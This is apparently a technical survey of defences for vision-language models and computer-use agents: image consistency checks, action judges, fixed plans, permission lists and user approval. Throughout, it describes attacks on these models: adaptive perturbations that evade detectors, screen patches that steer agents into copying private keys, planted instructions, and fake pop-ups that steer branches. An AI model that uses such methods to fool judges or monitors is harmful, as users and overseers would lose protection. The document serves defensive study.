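An image generated from a correct caption of the dog photo shows a different dog and frisbee. Its pixels differ completely from the photo's, but the embeddings of the two images should be close. If the caption describes a fire hydrant instead, the generated image shows a hydrant and the similarity falls.

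The threshold $\tau$ is the value that gives the largest gap between the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images flagged. Finding it requires examples of attacks, and Fares and colleagues recommend recalibrating it for each generator and encoder.

A fixed generator and encoder would give an attacker a fixed target, so the stochastic version of MirrorCheck chooses them at random for each image. It picks one generator from a pool that includes Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, and one to ten encoders from another pool. It also adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights, uses the noisy weights only once, and averages the encoders' similarity scores.

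This version classified 90% to 99% of images correctly against fixed attacks on four older models, including BLIP-2. Its accuracy was 85% on LLaVA, 81% on OpenFlamingo and only 67% on MiniGPT-4, where CIDER and JailGuard both reached 85%.

MirrorCheck, using one encoder to protect BLIP, caught 90.5% of attacks and flagged 9.6% of clean images. Half the test images were attacks, which hides the problem of false alarms. If attacks were rare, nearly all alarms would be false, as with SnapGuard. Fares and colleagues report that accuracy improves as the share of clean images rises to 99.9%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9% on that mix.

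The full process takes about 15 seconds per image. Fares and colleagues say that using fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds, but that figure seems to leave out the similarity calculation, which they report takes about 10 seconds.

### Attackers who know about MirrorCheck

An adaptive attacker needs an image that produces the wrong caption and still resembles the picture generated from that caption. Optimising for both is difficult because the caption consists of discrete words, so gradients cannot pass from the generated picture back to the original pixels. Fares and colleagues trained a small network to get around this, then averaged over the random choices in the defence.

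At low and medium levels of weight noise, detection accuracy in the main adaptive test was close to 95% with three encoders and above 98% with seven or more. But the test used only ten image pairs and 100 rounds of optimisation, compared with 10,000 rounds in FARE's tests.

A second attack, with a different objective, was much more effective. When MirrorCheck used one encoder and the attacker knew which, its accuracy fell to 55%, or 50% with noise added to the weights. With five known encoders, accuracy was 75%, or 85% with noise. When MirrorCheck used one encoder and the attacker had to guess which and use a substitute, accuracy was 90%. Keeping an encoder secret therefore seems to help more than adding noise to a known one, although these figures also come from very few images.

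Evading detection made the attacks less effective, lowering the average similarity between the model's caption and the attacker's target caption from 0.73 to between 0.60 and 0.67. Without a similarity score for unrelated captions, it is hard to say how many of those attacks had effectively failed.

### CIDER compares the image with the question

CIDER checks for images that an attacker has optimised to make a model answer harmful requests. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that such an image captures some of the meaning of a harmful request. They paired 40 requests with five attacked images and five clean ones, and the attacked images' embeddings were almost always closer to the request's embedding than the clean images' were.

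The similarity varied so much from one request to another that no single threshold could separate the two groups. CIDER therefore measures how much the similarity drops when a diffusion model cleans the image. If $E_q$ is the embedding of the question, $E_x$ that of the original image and $E_x^{(k)}$ that of the image after $k$ denoising steps, CIDER refuses the request when

$$\cos(E_q,E_x)-\cos(E_q,E_x^{(k)})>\tau$$

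for any of the versions it checks, which are 50 steps apart and go up to 350. Denoising should remove the harmful meaning hidden in an attacked image but change the meaning of an ordinary photo very little.

CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 attacked pairs and added about one second per input. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0%, so the attacks that CIDER missed produced no harmful answers. It also detected 93.9% of images made with a second optimisation method.

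CIDER lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, by about 30%. Xu and colleagues blame its rule of refusing whenever it flags an image, and their choice of threshold probably contributed too. They set it so that 95% of clean photos would pass, but they had paired those photos with harmful requests unrelated to the picture. Normal questions are about the picture, so denoising that blurs the subject can lower the similarity between question and image even without an attack. Answering from the denoised image instead of refusing preserved ordinary performance but gave up much of the protection.

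### Multi-Shield rejects labels that don't fit

Multi-Shield protects a classifier, which makes the comparison simpler because there is a fixed list of possible answers. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, turn each label into a short description, such as "Picture of a dog". CLIP then scores the similarity $h(x,P_i)$ between the image and each description $P_i$. If the classifier has chosen label $j$, the rejection score is

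$$R(x)=\max_i h(x,P_i)-h(x,P_j).$$

When CLIP also ranks the classifier's label $j$ first, the score $R$ is zero and Multi-Shield returns the label. Otherwise $R$ is positive and Multi-Shield gives no answer. Suppose the classifier labels an image as a hydrant, but CLIP scores the dog description at 0.29 and the hydrant description at 0.18. Then $R$ is 0.11, so Multi-Shield gives no answer.

Villani and colleagues count an attacked image as handled safely if the system labels it correctly or rejects it. With perturbations of 8/255, four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers handled 10% to 27% of attacked images safely on their own and 88% to 89% with Multi-Shield. Multi-Shield also lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 to 8 points, because it rejected some correct answers.

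When an adaptive attacker tried to make both models agree on the same wrong label, the share handled safely fell to between 17% and 33%, only about 5 to 7 percentage points better than with no check. The benefit was larger for ordinary classifiers on some smaller datasets. On Caltech-101, three classifiers that otherwise had almost no resistance handled 39% to 71% of adaptive attacks safely with the check. CLIP itself is a weak checker, since the same attack aimed at CLIP alone reduced its accuracy to 0%.

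Multi-Shield also depends on meaningful labels, because a label such as "Class 1" describes nothing that CLIP can compare with the picture. Free text is also a problem because there is no list of every possible caption to choose from.

### JailGuard measures disagreement between answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, start from the observation that attacks tend to be more fragile than ordinary inputs. Their software makes eight altered copies of an image by rotating it, blurring it or reducing its number of colours. The protected model answers each copy, and JailGuard turns each answer into a vector $V_i$ by averaging the vectors of its words. It then computes

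$$S_{ij}=\cos(V_i,V_j),\qquad Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m S_{im}},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} .$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between two answers. $Q_i$ rescales one answer's similarities so that they sum to 1, like a probability distribution. $D_{ij}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions, which is large when the two answers differ greatly in their similarities to the rest. JailGuard raises an alarm if any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.025.

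Take three copies, where the first two answers describe a dog and the third describes a hydrant. Suppose the similarities are

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.3\\0.9&1&0.3\\0.3&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row sums to 2.2, so $Q_1$ is about (0.455, 0.409, 0.136). The third row sums to 1.6, so $Q_3$ is about (0.188, 0.188, 0.625). With natural logarithms, $D_{12}$ is about 0.005 and $D_{31}$ is about 0.64, which is far above the threshold. If each pair of answers had a similarity of 0.9, every divergence would be below 0.004 and the image would pass.

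The one exception to the formula is that JailGuard treats the input as an attack if the model refuses all eight copies, even though the answers agree and the divergence is tiny.

JailGuard's image test used 400 successful attacks and 600 harmless inputs on MiniGPT-4. Half of the attacks were perturbations, and half used words written in pictures. JailGuard caught 88% of the attacks, but its reported precision of 74% means it also flagged about 21% of the harmless inputs. These results may be slightly optimistic because the team tuned the threshold and the mix of alterations on 70% of the same data. They tested an adaptive attacker only on text.

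JailGuard works best when the model is already inclined to refuse. If a poorly trained model complies with a harmful request on every copy, the answers agree and JailGuard doesn't flag the request. Xu and colleagues saw this when they retested it on optimised images, where detection rates ranged from 32% on InstructBLIP to 94% on GPT-4V. Answering also took eight to nine times as long as usual.

### Later retests

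In October 2025, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* reported a harder comparison of all three detectors of harmful requests, using three open models and five attacks. VAJM perturbs the image, and UMK optimises both the image and the text. The other three manipulate the prompt without relying on perturbation. The figures are AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

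| Detector | Model | VAJM | UMK | Average of all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | LLaVA | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| MirrorCheck | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MirrorCheck | CogVLM | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| CIDER | LLaVA | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CIDER | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CIDER | CogVLM | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| JailGuard | LLaVA | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
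| JailGuard | CogVLM | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

CIDER's score of 0.35 on LLaVA is surprising because Xu and colleagues used the same attack, VAJM, in their main test. Different harmless inputs may explain much of the gap between the two results. If denoising reduces the similarity between ordinary questions and their images, as the MM-Vet results suggest, CIDER will rank many of these harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

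MirrorCheck's poor scores are less surprising because it checks for wrong descriptions. A harmful answer doesn't describe the picture, so how similar the two are depends largely on the topic.

Both retests come from teams promoting their own detectors, who may not have used the best settings for the rival methods. MirrorCheck and CIDER did better in Yeon and colleagues' FlowGuard comparison. Even so, detectors whose scores drop from 0.93 to 0.36 when the model changes need to be recalibrated and tested on each new model.

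Evidence on the strongest current attacks is missing. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) notes that existing detectors, including MirrorCheck, often lack tests on the latest attacks. Its experiments use M-Attack and FOA-Attack, but they compare against the published detector PIP rather than any of the four methods here.

### Attacks that leave image and text in agreement

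An image–text check finds agreement when an instruction is written in the image, because the words are part of the image. If a page contains "open this link" in pale letters, a caption that reports those words is correct, and a picture generated from the caption should contain similar words. Xu and colleagues limit CIDER to optimised perturbations for a similar reason and suggest text recognition for words in pictures.

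Vague captions can make the similarity low even without an attack. "An animal outdoors" is true of the dog photo, but a generator could draw a horse in a field from it. An attacker can also aim for a caption so general that the image generated from it resembles almost any photo. MirrorCheck's scores for clean and attacked images already overlap a lot. With one encoder and UniDiffuser as the protected model, clean images scored from 0.24 to 0.93, and attacked ones from 0.12 to 0.87. Short answers are worse, since a generator can't draw a useful picture from "yes" or "two". A defender could request a separate caption for the check, but that caption might be correct even when the answer to the user's question is wrong.

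Small details barely affect an embedding of the whole image. If an attacker makes the model read a price of £40 as £400, the picture drawn from the answer still shows a shop page with a price on it. *BlackMirror* (2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors for tampered image generators, where a method based on overall similarity often missed changes to a single object.

JailGuard can miss details in the same way. If seven of its eight answers are identical, the eighth must have a similarity below about 0.72 to the others for the divergence to reach 0.025. Two long sentences that differ by one digit would normally have a much higher similarity, because JailGuard averages over all their words.

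A checker can also share the model's weakness if both use the same encoder. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog so that its embedding is close to that of a fire hydrant, and the model answers "a fire hydrant". If the checker generates a picture from that answer and compares it with the photo, the two will appear to match because the encoder gives them similar embeddings.

In one of MirrorCheck's own tests, on attacks against UniDiffuser, one CLIP encoder gave attacked images an average similarity of 0.81 and clean images 0.75, so the attacked images looked more consistent. Detection accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, probably because the attacker had tuned the images on that encoder or a closely related one. Averaging five encoders raised accuracy to 87%, though the best single encoder reached 92%.

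An attacker can often control a model's text output by attacking only its encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) did this to four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, and substantially changed their descriptions. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that pull an image's embedding towards a chosen text, which raises the score that an image–text check uses.

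Newer detectors try not to rely on a single similarity score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, examine the pattern of scores between an image and many general descriptions, because an attack can leave the usual similarities looking plausible. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, address the problem that some normal images score as high as attacks. They combine scores from several CLIP layers and use a second classifier to confirm each alarm. This caught 99.97% of successful attacks from one standard method, with 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The strongest competing detector caught 95.56%, with 89 false alarms. Both methods are closer to distribution checks than to a comparison of the model's answer with the picture.

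### Consistency and the four test cases

MirrorCheck is best suited to the perturbed photo, because a caption about a hydrant doesn't match a picture of a dog. It should catch many fixed attacks if its encoders differ from the model's. It may miss attacks such as M-Attack, which attackers prepare on open encoders, because MirrorCheck uses open encoders too. An attack that transfers to GPT or Claude may well transfer to MirrorCheck. JailGuard could catch the photo if blurring lets the model recognise the dog in some copies but not in others. If the perturbation survives or fails in every copy, the answers agree and JailGuard misses the attack.

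There is no useful evidence that any of the four methods works against the screen patch. A caption of the whole page may be accurate even when the agent picks the wrong product. Multi-Shield's rule might adapt better, since a second encoder could check whether the chosen product's photo matches its listed name. But the attacker could target that encoder as well. JailGuard would need different alterations, because rotating a screenshot changes the correct coordinates of a click. Its 21% false alarm rate is also too high for an agent.

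Comparing answers across copies is a more promising way to catch the written instruction than comparing the image with a caption. Blur may erase faint letters in some copies, so that the model obeys the instruction in some answers and ignores it in others. JailGuard's test set included harmful requests written in pictures, which a model may refuse. A model is probably less likely to refuse a command to open a link, and large, clear text would stay legible in every copy, so the answers might not differ.

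The plausible pop-up passes all of these checks. A caption that mentions a welcome message and a "Continue" button is correct, and the model will probably describe the box the same way in every copy.

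## Checking actions before they are carried out

Action validation checks an agent's proposed action against the user's task and permissions before any program carries it out. If the action fails the check, the validator blocks it or prompts the user to approve it.

A validator has to work out what an action would do, such as where a link leads or which file a command copies. Filtering an answer for harmful words is not enough. The filter finds none in "click(412, 630)", even if the click starts a malware download, and it may flag an answer that quotes a dangerous command but changes nothing on the computer.

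### From a screen patch to an executed command

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced screen patches from the screenshot to the executed command. The attacker controlled a 700-by-500-pixel rectangle on a web page and could change each pixel value by about 32 brightness steps. The user asked for something harmless, such as a short work log, but the attacker wanted the agent to open a terminal and run a command that would copy a private key, edit a settings file or stop a service.

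The team combined 15 such goals with two page designs and four harmless tasks, then ran the 120 combinations on each of five open models. They trained the patches separately for each model.

| Model | Wrote the attacker's text | Text became the intended action | Command took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
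| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The fall from 84.5% to 20.3% came from rendering problems and agent errors, not security checks. Browser rendering distorted some patches. Some models surrounded the command with explanations that the agent's software couldn't parse, and others went back to the user's task before finishing the attacker's. UI-TARS wrote the attacker's text every time but did no damage, because it misclicked and repeated itself. A more reliable agent would probably carry out more of these commands, so an attack that fails because of agent errors today could work after an upgrade. A validator would act on the 47% of cases that produced a well-formed action ready to run.

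In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file the attacker wanted, and then continued installing the software the user had requested. Someone who checked only the finished task would not have noticed the copying.

This attacker had full access to each model and knew exactly where the patch would appear. In a separate test, the patch worked in 11 of 12 trials at its trained position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. The results therefore provide little evidence about closed models, but they show that a picture can cause real changes on a machine.

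### Fixed rules and permission lists

The simplest validator is a list of what the agent may do. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a strict example for coding agents, a network proxy that refuses every connection to domains outside a fixed list of 205. The model's output does not affect the list.

Rules are harder to write for an agent that works by clicking. In the AgentHijack tests, every harmless task needed a terminal, so a rule against opening one would have blocked the user's work as well. A rule about screen coordinates would not work either, because the same click can open an email on one page and delete it on another. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) forbade an agent from navigating directly to a particular site, but the agent reached it through a search engine.

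The proposed solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to websites. Adding an item to a basket or placing an order eventually produces a request with a recognisable address and contents, whatever the agent clicks. Website developers would publish a map from requests to meanings, such as "view cart" or "place order", along with a set of possible permissions. Before the agent starts, a language model reads only the user's task and the descriptions of those permissions, and picks the narrowest set that allows the task. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension enforces it.

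Permissions can include conditions, such as a maximum price, and a counter can stop an agent from exceeding a $50 limit by placing two $49 orders. The best language models picked the right permissions more than 94% of the time, and enforcement increased running time by 7.25% to 15%.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest 55-inch television at a named shop, a task like one in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. A box on the page offers member prices, and the agent proposes signing in on an unknown site. A permission list that covers only the shop and its usual partners would block the request. This check is reliable only if it uses the request's true destination and a list that someone drew up without relying on the page.

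The list is harder to draw up when the user doesn't name a site, as in "find me the cheapest television". ceLLMate refuses such tasks, which is safe but rules out the open-ended price comparison many people would want. The system also depends on websites publishing accurate maps. Meng and colleagues built one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations. Where a map is incomplete, the protection is no better than what exists today.

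Rules also cover only what their writers foresaw. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 rules, which missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a field they hadn't been written for. However, the model judges in the same study missed largely different actions.

### A model that judges whether the action fits the task

A second language model can compare each proposed action with the user's request. The best-documented example is DeAction, which Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built for agents that operate a computer. They count an action as aligned if it meets three conditions:

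1. The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, and not some other instruction found on the screen.
2. It has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences.
3. It can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task, even indirectly.

An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned. The judge receives the task, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a written summary of earlier steps. It doesn't need access to the agent's weights or reasoning.

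DeAction first runs a fast check, which approves actions that are obviously necessary, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. All other actions go through a slower analysis, which looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the click or keystroke means, predicts its consequences and compares all of this with the task. If the action is rejected, the explanation goes back to the agent, which gets up to three chances to propose something better.

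Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions from recorded runs, of which 1,000 were misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. Each alarm usually costs only a retry, which explains why the live tests show little loss of usefulness:

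| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary tasks completed, DeAction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% | 4% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% | 39.0% | 39.6% |

These live tests used a different judge, GPT-5.1 Instant. On the labelled set, it had caught 86.4% of the misaligned actions, but only 73.4% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. The attack rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test tasks. With so few tasks, a measured attack rate of 6% means the true rate could be between about 1% and 17%. Each step took 28.1 seconds on average, including 7.2 seconds for the judge.

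In the television example, the judge has to decide whether signing in helps to find the lowest price. If the box promises member prices, signing in plausibly does help. To refuse correctly, the judge needs evidence either that the site is not the shop's or that the price is visible without an account. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could get past both the fast check and the search for planted text. They also saw the judge wrongly reject actions when it defined relevance too narrowly. Zhang and colleagues found that DeAction, when run with a smaller judge model, let most of their fixed pop-up attacks through and interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs by one type of agent.

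A judge that reads the screenshot also reads whatever the attacker has put there. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a judge in Google's browser agent that avoids this by receiving only a description of the proposed action, never the web page. An attacker therefore can't use the page to address the judge directly, but the judge has less context for deciding whether the action makes sense. Parker gives no figures for the judge's accuracy.

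Some evidence suggests that judges help newer agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from an outside firm, using text tools and browser screenshots. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts without a judge and 5.83% with OpenAI's judge. Against the latest Claude models, they succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts even without a judge, so the tests provide little evidence of how much Anthropic's judge added. Anthropic sells one of the products in this comparison, and the attacks weren't designed to get past either judge.

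### Plans fixed before the agent reads the page

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 for agents that work through text-based tools, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from a web page or an email, a separate, quarantined model extracts it. The quarantined model has no tools and can only supply values to the program, not add steps to it.

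A false value can still do damage. If the plan is to email a report to an address given in a document, an attacker who edits the document can redirect the report. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, ordinary code compares these records with a policy and returns "allow" or "deny". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test set for tool-using agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

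For the television task, the plan would be to open the shop's site, search, sort by price and report the lowest price. Nothing on the page can add a sign-in step. If the plan included signing in to the shop, the password's record would list the shop as its only permitted reader, and the policy would stop the agent from sending the password elsewhere. For the system to refuse correctly, the plan must include every step the task legitimately needs, and the policy must identify where each tool call sends its data.

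Both requirements are hard to meet when the agent works through a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the planner write branches for everything that might appear. At each point, the quarantined model describes the screen, a second call answers a yes-or-no question about the description (such as whether a cookie banner is visible), and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, against 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. About half the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

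Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of an agent's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Only 28% of the tasks succeeded on the first attempt. The planner affected performance far more than the model that read the screen did, so planners from late 2026 would probably do better.

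They also had to leave out the data policies, because a policy can check the recipient in a call to a "send email" tool, but a click has only coordinates. Without these policies, the system is open to an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker tricks the quarantined model into choosing a harmful branch that is already in the plan. For example, many plans include a step for dismissing cookie banners, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click it and land on the attacker's site.

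Foerster and colleagues tried two checks against this. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code worked on simple banners, because the code labelled them as advertisements, but it failed on banners that could replace that label. Asking an independent model to confirm each click didn't stop an attack that used optimised pixels, even at a setting that produced many false alarms. Planned actions can therefore still be unsafe, although fixing the plan prevents an attacker from adding new ones.

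### Asking the user

The last form of validation is to stop and ask the user. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests showing the user the plan in advance, asking for confirmation of irreversible or unusual steps, and letting the user pause the agent or take over. High-impact actions generally need explicit approval. Parker writes that Chrome's agent asks before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, or pays for something.

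People reviewing an agent's actions often approve dangerous ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers review requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
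| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added gain from moving from a log to an explanation of the combined effect could be due to chance, since the range for the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. The explanation also depends on software that can work out the combined effect, and the team's monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

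People in daily use are likely to do worse than these volunteers, who saw an unsafe request every other time. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while a model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These were coding commands in a test environment, and Anthropic published the results when it made the judge its default, but these caveats can't account for such a wide gap. Anthropic's users also approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they are shown, so asking once about a plan may get more attention from users than asking about every step.

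If the agent in the television example asks "Click Continue?", the user has almost no information to judge by. A prompt reading "Sign in at an unfamiliar site that is not part of this shop" would make it easy to refuse. The prompt needs to show the real destination and what information would be sent, and the user needs to be paying attention when it appears.

### Destinations that a screenshot does not show

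All four forms have trouble when the validator receives only a screenshot. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the same visible box can lead to a download, a fake sign-in form or a page that requests permissions. If a harmless page and a harmful one have identical pixels, the validator cannot tell which one to block, however good its model is.

Waiting for the next screenshot lets the validator inspect the sign-in form before the agent types anything, but that is too late to prevent the download, which starts as soon as the agent clicks.

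The validator therefore needs information from outside the picture. It can read the link's address in the page's code, but the page may change between the check and the click. Checking the request as it leaves the browser, as ceLLMate does, avoids that problem. But an unfamiliar address may belong to the shop's payment company, so the validator also needs a way to tell which sites belong to the task.

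### Answers that lead to no action

Action validation doesn't help when a model only captions photos or answers questions, because the model takes no actions to check. A caption that calls a dog a fire hydrant doesn't open a file or contact a website, so it reaches the user unchecked. A false reading of a medical scan also goes unchecked, and the harm comes from what a person does in response.

The problem can also affect an agent whose actions are all permitted. Suppose the user has allowed purchases under £50, and an altered picture makes the agent misread a £400 price as £40. A validator that relies on the agent's reading will approve the purchase, while one that takes the price from the shop's order request will block it.

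### The case for fixed boundaries

Fixed rules and CaMeL's policies leave the final decision to ordinary code, where a model's output can't change it. Bhattarai and Vu argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) that agents with access to private data need this kind of boundary. A language model processes the user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same way, so nothing in its input proves where an instruction came from. An attacker can imitate even the markers that separate the two, because they are also text. A trained filter has to decide from content the attacker controls, so some attacks may get past it.

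They compare this with attacks on databases, where programs once treated text typed by visitors as commands. The lasting fix was to send commands and data separately, so that the database no longer ran visitors' text as commands.

In this design, the model may propose only actions from a fixed list. Separate code checks each proposal against the user's identity, the permissions and the labels on the data, and another component carries out the action only if it passes. If that code is correct and no action can bypass it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the difficult part is writing a correct policy and closing every way around it.

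The argument is persuasive that a learned judge cannot guarantee safety. If a judge stops 95% of attempts and an attacker gets 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. But the argument does not show that judges are useless. Bhattarai and Vu prove only that an attacker's chance of fooling a learned filter is above zero, which could mean one in two or one in a billion, and they accept that training can lower the success rate of attacks.

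Bhattarai and Vu answer the objection that fixed boundaries make agents less useful by arguing that every deployment limits its agent somehow, and that explicit limits are better than ones the model has to infer. They aim to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and lose less than 10% of task success, but report no test of either target. Results from other systems suggest that the effect on performance depends on where the boundary lies. Foerster and colleagues' agent lost most of its first-attempt successes when the whole plan was fixed in advance. ceLLMate limits which requests may leave the browser, and this adds little time, provided the user names the site.

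Users also tend to switch off limits they find inconvenient. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks switched off.

The other objection, that rules can't judge intent, is harder to answer. Ning and colleagues point out that an agent can stray from its task without breaking any rule, for example by buying the wrong television from an authorised shop. Bhattarai and Vu concede this, since they claim only to prevent forbidden actions, not every harmful one. The objection is a good reason to keep a judge for choices within the permitted range. But a fixed rule should still decide whether a password may go to an unknown site, because that decision doesn't require understanding the user's intentions.

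### Outcomes on the four test cases

Validation gives no protection in the perturbed-photo case, because the model only outputs a caption. If an agent later acted on the caption, a validator could limit the damage, but the caption would still be wrong.

How well action checks work against the screen patch depends on what the attacker wants. A command to copy a private key, as in AgentHijack, is unrelated to the user's task, so a rule or a judge has a good chance of stopping it. Nobody has tested whether those patches would also mislead a judge that reads the same screenshot. The test case is harder because the user asked the agent to choose an item, and the attacker's item may be on a permitted site. Rules would allow that choice, and a judge would have to compare the products itself, perhaps from the same altered image.

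This layer works best against written instructions, because a planted command to open a link or forward an email usually departs from the task. DeAction cut the success rate of planted instructions from as much as 60% to 6% or less. Fixing the plan in advance prevents the agent from adding such a step. An attacker could still use the hidden text to change a value in a planned step, such as an email address, so the data needs checking too.

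A validator can catch the plausible pop-up only if it can find out where the button leads. A screenshot-based judge can't, and neither can a user who sees only "Click Continue?". A permission list applied to the browser's requests would block both the download and the fake sign-in form if they came from an unlisted site, however convincing the pop-up looked. It would fail if the attacker could host them on a permitted site, or if the task was so open-ended that almost any site had to be allowed.

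## Assembling the layers and the argument for stacking them

No single layer covers all four test cases, so a developer has to combine several to cover them all. How well the combination works depends on both the choice of layers and how the developer connects them.

### Blocking stacks and cascades

In a blocking stack, every input goes through every layer and any layer can stop it, so an attack must pass them all to succeed. In a cascade, a fast check comes first, and an input that passes it skips the rest. This saves time on harmless inputs, but an attack that passes the first check never reaches the later ones.

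Suppose two checks each catch 90% of attacks and flag 5% of harmless images, and their errors are independent. If either check can block an image, the pair catches 99% of attacks and flags 9.75% of harmless images. If the system blocks an image only when both checks flag it, the pair catches 81% of attacks but flags only 0.25% of harmless images.

Putting the fastest check first saves a lot of time in a cascade but very little in a blocking stack. Nearly all inputs are harmless, so a blocking stack runs nearly all its checks on nearly every input, whatever their order. Running checks in parallel saves more time. SnapGuard takes 1.8 seconds and FlowGuard takes 1.3, so on similar hardware the pair would take 3.1 seconds in sequence and 1.8 in parallel. But some checks have to wait, such as an action validator, which can't start until the model has proposed an action.

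### VALD's four stages

VALD, the defence that merges captions of altered copies of an image, is a cascade. Kadvil and colleagues designed it so that most harmless images would need only the first stage.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | VALD compares the embedding of the image with those of ten altered copies. If they are similar, it returns the model's ordinary caption and stops. | 1.9, including the caption |
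| Captioning | The model captions each of the ten copies. | 18.0 |
| Late detection | VALD applies JailGuard's formula to the captions. If they agree, it returns the ordinary caption and stops. | 0.2 |
| Consolidation | A larger language model merges the captions into one. | 2.8 |

An image that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds with no defence. An image that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. SmoothVLM, which has no early exit, takes 52.7 seconds for every image in the same setup.

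The ten copies $T_1(x),\dots,T_{10}(x)$ come from cropping, masking, blurring and compressing the image $x$. VALD treats the image as clean if

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{sim}\big(E(x),\,E(T_k(x))\big)\ \ge\ \tau ,$$

where $E$ is the vision encoder and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two embeddings are. Kadvil and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ using clean images only, so that about 5% of them would fall below it. They needed no examples of attacks. The threshold does depend on the kind of picture, though. When they applied the one set on COCO photos to another photo collection, Flickr8k, it still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean images.

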